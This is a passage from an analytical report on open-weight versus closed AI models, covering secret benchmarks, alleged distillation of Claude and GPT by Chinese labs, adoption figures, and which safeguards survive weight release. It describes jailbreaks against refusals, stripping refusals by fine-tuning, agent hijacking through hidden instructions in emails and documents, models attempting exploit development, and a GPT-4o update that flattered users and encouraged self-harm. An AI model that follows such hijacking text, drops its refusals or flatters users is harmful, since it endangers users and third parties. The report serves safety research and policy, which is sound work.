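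NIST has long tested companies' face-recognition software similarly, using photographs it never releases and publishing detailed results. Truong and colleagues rate trust in these tests as high because NIST is a neutral government body. The government has a harder time claiming neutrality when it sees a contest between its own industry and a rival's. To follow the compromise, CAISI would have to publish PortBench's full design and a few retired tasks, and let an outside group audit the rest.

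Private companies that make secret tests can have conflicts of interest too. Some also sell data or advice to the developers they rank, and may be tempted to design a test that favours a client, which is hard to detect when the test is secret.

Secret tests also leak, more readily to developers of closed models than to developers of open-weight ones. To test a closed model, the tester normally has to send every question to the developer's or its cloud partner's servers. Anyone who handles the request could store it, even by accident, and a later model might be trained on it. An open-weight model can run on the tester's own machines, as V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did at CAISI, so its developer never receives the questions. The longer a private test stays in use, the more chances closed-model developers have had to see it, and the weaker the evidence that a closed model's lead on it would carry over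 to new problems.

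## Distillation and performance on real work

Kimi K3 did well in coding and office work but badly in advanced mathematics, and British government testers found its hacking skills well behind the frontier. The Decoder suggested that both weaknesses could be signs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. American developers and officials say that Chinese developers have distilled Claude and GPT on a huge scale. If so, some of the skill behind an open-weight model's score came from a closed model and may not extend far beyond the tasks the developer chose to copy.

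### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects prompts, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the responses. The developer usually discards bad ones, such as code that fails its tests, then trains a new model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, as in ordinary pretraining.

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that in a 2015 paper, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained the student model to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "river" a 60% chance of being the next word and "stream" 30%, the student can learn both numbers from one example. A customer of a closed model generally sees only the word it outputs, so the student needs many examples to learn the same probabilities.

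Developers particularly want the teacher's reasoning, which closed services usually hide. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, says answers without their reasoning are very hard to train on (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). He adds that a typical training set for this stage has about a million prompts, and that finding good prompts is often the hardest part.

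Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the large gains in ability come from the next stage, reinforcement learning, which has to use the student's own attempts and not the teacher's. But distilled answers can help that stage get started. A student that solves a task once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly earn no reward in 16 attempts, and so learn nothing. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, it has a 56% chance of at least one success in those 16 attempts. Beren replies that a developer can get the same start by collecting the student's own rare successes, though this takes more computing, and that the lack of a first success seldom holds training back.

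Distillation should help most on tasks that resemble the prompts given to the teacher model. If a developer has the teacher fix thousands of programs, the student model trained on the results will learn a lot about fixing programs but little about contract law. Some habits, such as checking its work, may carry over to other tasks. If the prompts resemble a benchmark, distillation also trains the student on the task being tested.

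### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

An early experiment showed how large the difference between covered and uncovered tasks could be. In the spring of 2023, several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training data.

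The researchers used two datasets. The broad one contained nearly 90,000 conversations and answers that people had posted online. The targeted one contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge.

About 70 crowd workers compared the broadly trained models with ChatGPT in a blind test on 255 new prompts. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The results for accuracy on Natural Questions were very different from these ratings.

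| Model | No ChatGPT data | Broad data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. The targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while the broad data lowered both models' scores. The broad data also did not improve scores on MMLU or the programming test HumanEval.

The crowd workers had apparently been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms in the same format as ChatGPT but got everything wrong.

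Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should concentrate on better base models, because performance on all the tests improved steadily with base model size. Developers have largely done so, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2023 study. Distillation has changed too. Developers now use far more data, try to collect long reasoning and complete agent sessions, and follow distillation with extensive reinforcement learning. The 2023 result is therefore poor evidence that distillation can't improve a modern model's real abilities. The study's finding that copying a particular skill is much easier than copying general ability is more likely to hold, though nobody has repeated the experiment on a model of K3's size.

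### What American developers allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to CyberScoop. Interconnects estimated the amount of text in the February cases by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column of the table applies that assumption to all four companies.

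| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

For comparison, the Allen Institute's open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the corresponding stage of training. Interconnects considered DeepSeek's share negligible, but thought the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax together could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's requests concerned coding, data analysis, tool use, computer use and vision. K3 later did well in these fields, though any company that wanted to sell agents would have trained for most of them anyway.

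The US government took up the accusations in April, when a memorandum from the White House science office found that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running deliberate campaigns of this kind on an industrial scale, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build K3. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies believed by the middle of 2026 that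 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, September 30, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot. OpenAI said it had found a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked a core group of those involved to Moonshot. The campaign is unlikely to have contributed much to Moonshot's K3, though Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that it helped. K3 came out on July 16, while the activity began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, at up to 16,000 requests.

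The campaign could have mattered more for K3's successor. In October The Information reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the three companies did not immediately reply to questions. If the report is right, distillation may also help explain K3.1 Pro's eleven-point rise on the Intelligence Index, which Moonshot credits to extra computing power. GPT-6 Astra had been public since at least early September, so there were several weeks to collect its answers and train on them.

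Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, details of the requests and, in Moonshot's case, a match with the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, and even if accurate, it would establish only who sent the requests. Only the Chinese developers' own records would show which responses were used in a finished model and how much they improved it.

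### The replies and the case for distillation

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions for AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

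Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the White House in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his joke that if Fable 5 came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But Fable 5 was available in June, before a US export-control order suspended access for about 20 days. Moonshot therefore had more time than Xian implied, although Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to be K3's teacher. Xian also did not address the older Claude models covered by Anthropic's February complaint.

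The ministry's point about American practice is partly right. Thinking Machines, an American company, began fine-tuning its Inkling model on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Developers also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the technique itself legitimate. Beren compares distillation to paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, as American laboratories do. He argues that Chinese laboratories could hire experts too, but that using a model is much cheaper.

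The American companies object mainly to how their rivals got the data. Moonshot published the weights that Thinking Machines learned from, whereas Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and forbids customers to use it for distillation. Someone can reasonably defend distillation without defending the use of thousands of false accounts to collect the data. Whether any of this amounts to theft is a separate question. Several experts in Shen's article point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and a specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) says that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

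### How much of the gap distillation explains

Independent tests suggest that K3 has learned from text written by Claude. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*, researchers found K3 unusually good at predicting Claude's reasoning. Users have reported that K3 introduces itself as Claude. But *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that telling K3 it was Claude did not change its style or behavior, so any Claude material seems to have blended into a single personality. None of these tests measures how much Claude's text raised K3's benchmark scores. Claude's text is also widespread on the web, so a model could learn from some of it by accident.

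Estimates of how much distillation helps are opinions, and they differ widely. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Interconnects wrote at K3's launch that distillation had contributed little, if anything, to the model. Mowshowitz thinks it clearly helped but was far from the whole explanation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories such as Moonshot and less for large technology companies with their own data.

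K3's weakness in mathematics does not settle whether Moonshot used distillation to train it. The leading American models were very good at mathematics, so copying that skill well should have made K3 stronger at it. But the weakness suggests at most that Moonshot concentrated on other subjects, which it could have done with or without a teacher model.

A proper test would train only one of two copies of a base model on a teacher's outputs, give both the same reinforcement learning, and compare them on familiar and new tasks. DeepSeek did something similar in early 2025, when it trained a reasoning model from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The model worked, though it was less efficient and had some odd habits. This is good evidence that a developer can produce reasoning without a teacher, but it doesn't show how quickly Moonshot could have built a competitive agent.

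Anthropic's defences against distillation may provide a rough natural experiment. In October the company said that new measures had reduced harvesting of Claude's outputs by 90% to 99%. If distillation explains much of the short lag, models that begin training after this should fall further behind. But even if distillation matters, the lag may not grow, because developers can distil from another model instead. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and good open-weight models are now freely available.

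### From passing tests to useful work

A model's score can overstate its usefulness even without distillation or memorisation, because a benchmark checks only part of the job. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready to merge, because of faults such as missing tests and poor code quality. The study used one closed model, so it offers no direct evidence about the gap between open and closed models.

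GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, comes closer to ordinary office work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and involve producing work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. In the original version, professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Artificial Analysis's version, GDPval-AA, compares models with one another and uses a language model as the judge. K3.1 Pro's rating there is 303 points above K3's, so the judge should prefer its work about 85% of the time. Some of that preference could be for how the work is presented. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 rated the imitation models much as the crowd workers did, even though the models got facts wrong. A student model that has learned its teacher's polished style may therefore do better with such a judge than with a client who has to use the work.

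Results from users are also mixed. K3.1 Pro's 13th place on Agent Arena suggests that it is less useful on people's own tasks than its index score implies, though a low rank can reflect small differences when many models have similar scores. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach kept his usual harness and changed only the model. K3 felt very slow to him, although Artificial Analysis had measured it at 62 tokens per second against 57 for Claude Opus 4.8. He wondered whether it spent more time reasoning before it wrote anything useful. One person's impression proves little, but it shows why tokens per second may not predict how long a job takes.

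Closed models can also disappoint their users. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests of agents but was not better to use, which they attribute largely to Anthropic's more polished harness. Their preference for Fable 5 over K3 is likewise only partly based on the models' weights.

### Tokens, requests and revenue

Adoption figures depend heavily on price and on what they count, so they are a less objective measure of usefulness than they appear. Many come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In June 2026, the five models that processed the most tokens there were all open-weight, according to Mozilla data reported by Business Standard. But closed providers led by number of requests, with Google at 28.7% and Anthropic and OpenAI together at about 20%.

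Both rankings can be right, because open-weight models did more of the work that uses many tokens. An agent that reads and writes two million tokens to fix a program adds as much to the token total as a thousand chat questions of 2,000 tokens each. A model that needs more tokens for the same job also gets a larger share, even if it is no more popular or useful.

Open-weight models look much weaker when measured by revenue. Between May and September 2025, they handled about a fifth of activity on OpenRouter but brought in only 4% of the revenue, so closed models earned about six times as much per unit of use. In Mozilla's price comparison, closed models also cost nearly six times as much per request for broadly similar quality. The revenue split therefore mostly reflects the difference in price. Some customers may pay more because the closed model is better, but others may pay for support,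 a familiar name or a product that works only with that model. The figures also predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

OpenRouter's data leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines and those that buy closed models directly from the developer. In Mozilla's survey of more than 1,410 developers, 30% of those who chose open models gave cost as their main reason and 28% privacy. A hospital that keeps records on its own servers may accept a weaker model for the sake of privacy. Others may want a model that nobody can withdraw, unlike Fable 5, which was withdrawn from its customers in June.

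Mozilla also asked how many organisations had moved from trying a model to using it in production. Overall, 51% had done so with open models and 63% with closed ones. The rates were nearly equal at companies with 2 to 50 employees (53% and 54%), but not at those with more than 1,000 (57% and 73%). The overall rate for open models is lower than the rate in either of these groups, so mid-sized companies probably had the lowest rate. Mozilla attributes the gap at large companies to the support and managed services they can buy with closed models. Weaker capability could also contribute if large companies attempt harder jobs, but it is difficult to see why it would make so little difference to small ones.

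### An uneven gap

Cloutier and colleagues take the favourable view. They say that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow so quickly. As evidence of demand, they report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. (The comparison would be fairer with figures from the same month.)

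Mowshowitz, writing in July, was less impressed. K3's published scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests. He also thought much of its progress came from its size. After he allowed for scores that overstated its ability, K3 seemed close to what he would have expected from any Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

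These views are easier to reconcile if the size of the gap depends on the kind of work, as Lambert expects. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicts that open-weight developers will keep pace on established benchmarks and that their models will take a growing share of repetitive automation. A company that checks thousands of similar invoices a day can try an open-weight model on a few hundred, measure the errors and fine-tune it, whether or not the model can also do research mathematics.

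Lambert expects closed models to keep their lead as assistants to people who bring a new problem every hour, because he finds them more robust than open-weight models with similar scores. He also thinks the lead could grow. Anthropic and OpenAI run widely used coding products and could train their models on how users respond. A developer whose model runs mostly on other companies' servers sees much less of this feedback.

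## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

A developer has little power to prevent misuse of a model that runs on other people's machines. Once the weights are public, system-level safeguards, which operate outside the model and include monitoring, filters and account bans, work only where a host chooses to use them. Model-level safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests, are trained into the weights, but anyone with a copy can try to remove them.

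### The protections of a hosted model

Suppose someone asks a closed model for help breaking into a hospital's network. The request goes to the developer's servers, where a filter may block it before it reaches the model. A second filter may block the reply. If both filters miss it, the developer may notice the conversation later, close the account and adjust the filters or the model so that similar requests fail. If the model proves much more dangerous than expected, the developer can withdraw it.

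| Protection | On the developer's own service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can search all use for signs of misuse | Nobody else sees what a copy does on a private machine |
| Input and output filters | The developer runs them on every request | Each host decides whether to run them |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer can turn a customer away | A private copy needs no account |
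| Patches | One update changes the model for everyone | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies still work |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep running |
| Trained refusals | Most users can only try to get round them with prompts | Anyone with the weights can try to remove them |
| Knowledge left out of training | The developer controls any retraining | Others can retrain the model on what it missed |

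These protections are imperfect even on a hosted model. For example, Anthropic's account checks did not keep out the fraudulent accounts it described in its complaint about distillation.

Open-weight models have some system-level protection because most people use the largest ones through a host, which can monitor its customers and block requests. That may stop casual misuse, but a determined user can move to a host with weaker rules or run the same model privately. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody can apply such measures universally after a release.

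### Why a release cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and taken down the old one, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies people already had.

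A government order suspended access to Claude Fable 5, but a similar order could not have suspended access to Kimi K3 after July 27, when Moonshot published the weights.

People also fine-tune and compress their copies and upload the results, often in other countries and under other names. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Researchers are developing ways to trace a model's origins. Some tests can show from the weights alone whether two models were trained independently, and developers can build identifying marks into a model. Tracing may help establish where a harmful model came from, but it does not disable the model.

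### Refusals in GLM-5.2

Trained refusals come with the weights, but someone who holds the weights can remove them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that this was possible in all 21 open-weight models tested, including some with special defences, and that the models largely kept their abilities. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, describes a benchmark that found almost no guardrails left in modified copies of open-weight models. Fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its refusals by accident, so a company that does this needs to test the model's safeguards again afterwards.

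CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2's refusals work when nobody has tampered with them. One private test contained 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, although each could run to 300 messages. These tasks require a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

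The likely reason is that these tasks did not state a malicious purpose. Security staff do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that always refused would be little use to them. The developer of a hosted model can check who a customer is or look for a pattern across many sessions, whereas a model on a private machine has only the text it is given. American and British testers who examined Kimi K3 later that month found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations either, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

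CAISI also asked the models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. The test measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

This comparison reflects differences in system-level safeguards as well as in how carefully each developer trained its model. CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards on, because that is how the public uses them. It tested GLM-5.2 without any, because that is how the model would normally run on a user's own machines. Some of the American models' refusals may therefore have come from filters that would be lost if their weights were released. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which might have given different results.

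GLM-5.2's resistance to agent hijacking is more likely to survive the release of its weights than its refusals are. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could make an agent act against its user. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also withstood CAISI's automated search for new attacks better than the other open-weight models, though not as well as the American closed ones. The person running the model has no reason to remove this protection because it benefits them, whereas a malicious user would want to remove refusals, which mostly protect other people.

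### Why prompt-only tests give a lower bound

CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only what they could achieve with prompts. Someone who has the weights can use the original model or any modified version they can make or download, so the potential for misuse depends on whichever version gives the most harmful help. A prompt-only test tries to measure how much harmful help the original gives. The most harmful version gives at least that much and can give much more.

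In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the released model scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI modified for the test scored above the company's baseline for human experts. Anyone who judged the risk from the released model's refusals would have missed this capability.

Prompt-only tests are more informative for a closed model, since most users can't change the weights. They can still understate the model's danger if testers miss the most effective prompts.

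A model may attempt every exploit task and fail at all of them, so a high compliance rate does not show dangerous ability. Evaluators have to measure separately what a model can do when it does not refuse. For an open-weight model, that measurement is a much better guide to the risk than the refusal rate.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Because models easily lose their refusals, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They removed material related to biological threats from the training data of some models and left it in for others.

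The filter had two stages. A quick search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. One version of the filter removed everything the search flagged. Another used the second stage for the last part of the training data, where it removed about half as many documents as the first version. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

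The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. A program that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in the cloze format.

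The filtered models scored near chance on the cloze version and matched the unfiltered model in other subjects. They also substantially resisted retraining meant to restore the knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Defences added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much retraining. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

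Filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but that protection did not survive retraining. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find some of the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. However, an expert usually searches better than a novice, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the same is true of large models.

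Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. In other experiments, removing toxic text did not reliably make models resist harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. Filtering is difficult for hacking because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

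How much material the developer removes probably matters too. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two did about equally well in biology, perhaps because a model can still easily learn a fact that appears in many documents from half of them.

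### How much retraining undoes the filtering

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps could probably run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

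*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) tested data filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Withholding viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins, with hardly any loss elsewhere, and the effect was stronger in larger models. But retraining the models on the withheld data restored nearly all the lost performance with very little compute.

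The cost rose with model size, so filtering could be a bigger obstacle in much larger models. The estimate also leaves out the work of finding and preparing data, which was easy here because most of it was public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with limits on access to the data or the models.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and first filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which adjust the weights to make the training text more probable, they added one that made a sample of the removed medical text less probable.

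The researchers then retrained each model on medical papers until it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. For the middle column, they had filtered the data and, after training, tried to remove the remaining medical knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering only | Filtering, then removal after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
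|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the necessary retraining by about 20, and the advantage grew with model size. The general loss hardly changed, though the model became somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject. The barrier was still low in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of the text in the model's original training data.

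The figures for filtering alone look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model may learn to predict typical medical prose long before it can answer difficult factual questions. *Deep Ignorance* also used larger models and different filters.

Claims about how long such defences last need some caution. Casper and colleagues note that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of retraining or more, while other teams have broken the best defences added after training within several hundred steps. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) likewise finds that defences against harmful fine-tuning erode as training continues, and stresses that the attacker decides how long to keep training. A model's developer can therefore make misuse harder but cannot limit the resources others put into it.

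### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about cyberattacks and finding software flaws from the reinforcement learning tasks and from the text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It kept the general programming tasks.

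The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's internal test of software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%.

The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the roughly 57 points the new model would otherwise have gained over K3's 33.3% success rate. The rest of the improvement probably came largely from better general programming and agentic skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

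This filtering may also be less durable than the kind in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models had never seen most of the material in question. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it probably still has whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot's two scores show how the filtering affected the released model, but not how much retraining it would take to restore the lost points. Still, Moonshot did something useful by training a comparison version and publishing both scores, because outsiders can see how small the effect was.

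### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also try to find out what a hostile user could turn its model into while it can still keep the weights private. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a serious risk assessment has to cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss. The researchers then took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training technology to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

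In biology, the modified model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and about as well on average in tests by the non-profit SecureBio. It matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models. In hacking, the extra training helped little, and the model stayed below o3. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions fell short of "High", the company's term for abilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

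The study may still have underestimated what was possible. Its training dataset was fairly small, and the researchers did not give the model back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But they compared their modified model with unmodified open-weight rivals. If they had put the same effort into the rivals, gpt-oss would have looked like a smaller advance.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with models that are already public. If each new open-weight model is three points better than the last on some dangerous skill, every developer can say that its release adds little. After ten releases, the skill has risen by 30 points. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit on the skill.

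A worst-case test also goes out of date, because the developer runs it with the tools and training methods of the time, and people can apply better ones to the same weights years later. With a hosted model, the developer can repeat the test and add protections if the result changes.

Casper and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that they knew of no leading open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported such tests before release.

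### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model to a few testers or through a hosted service before publishing the weights. It can then watch for unexpected misuse, improve the model and change its plans if necessary. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own service for 11 days before it published the weights. American and British government testers used those days for the assessment that NIST published.

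Eleven days is a short time, and TechInformed reports that the testers ran only a selection of their evaluations because of how K3 was hosted. A trial period on a hosted service also can't show what people will do once they can modify the model, because users can only prompt it. To learn that, the developer has to do the worst-case testing itself or share the weights privately with outside testers. A delay protects people only if someone uses it to fix problems, warn those at risk or, if the results are bad enough, cancel the release.

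Some proposals would let developers keep some control for longer. In split deployment, users run most of the model on their own machines, while the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. The developer can then cut off a user, but the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. An attacker might also reconstruct the missing layers. Another proposal would encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters. Casper and colleagues treat these proposals as possible steps toward a full release, since nobody can run the whole model independently under either one.

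### What outsiders can do with the weights

Releasing a model's weights makes it harder to control but also easier to examine. Outside researchers testing a closed model depend on the developer for access and often can't tell whether the model or its filters have changed since the last test. OpenAI was right to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but outsiders then couldn't keep studying what had gone wrong. Anyone with enough hardware can still load the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested and check whether it behaves as CAISI reported. CAISI's safeguard questions are private, so other teams would have to write their own, but they would be testing the same model.

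A fixed version is useful outside research too. A hospital that has spent months testing a model on its own records can keep using exactly that version, because no provider can alter or retire it. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights. But the hospital won't receive corrections automatically, and it has to run its own filters and monitoring.

Researchers who have the weights can also study how a model produces its answers, by recording its internal activity or by changing parts of it and seeing how the output changes. O'Brien and colleagues published matching models trained with and without the filtered documents. Other researchers can use them to compare the insides of a model that never learned something with those of a model that learned it and then had it suppressed. This could help explain why defences added after training fail so easily. The matching models are small,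 but open weights also allow research close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues give independent safety research on DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

Much of what the public knows about weak safeguards comes from open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models because they had all the weights. The results can also benefit closed models. Filters on a hosted service sometimes miss harmful requests, and a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge would be a second line of defence.

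A developer could provide some of these benefits with less risk of misuse by giving selected researchers private access to the weights instead of releasing them publicly. But the developer would choose its own examiners and could end their access after an embarrassing result, and other teams could not easily repeat the work. Public weights let people examine a model even if its developer would rather they didn't.

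Published weights do not reveal how thoroughly a developer filtered its training data, which is one reason to support Casper and colleagues' call for openness about methods and evaluations as well. Few university groups can run a model as large as Kimi K3, let alone retrain it, so researchers have mostly studied safeguards in much smaller models. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much stricter filtering.

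## How soon dangerous cyber abilities reach open-weight models

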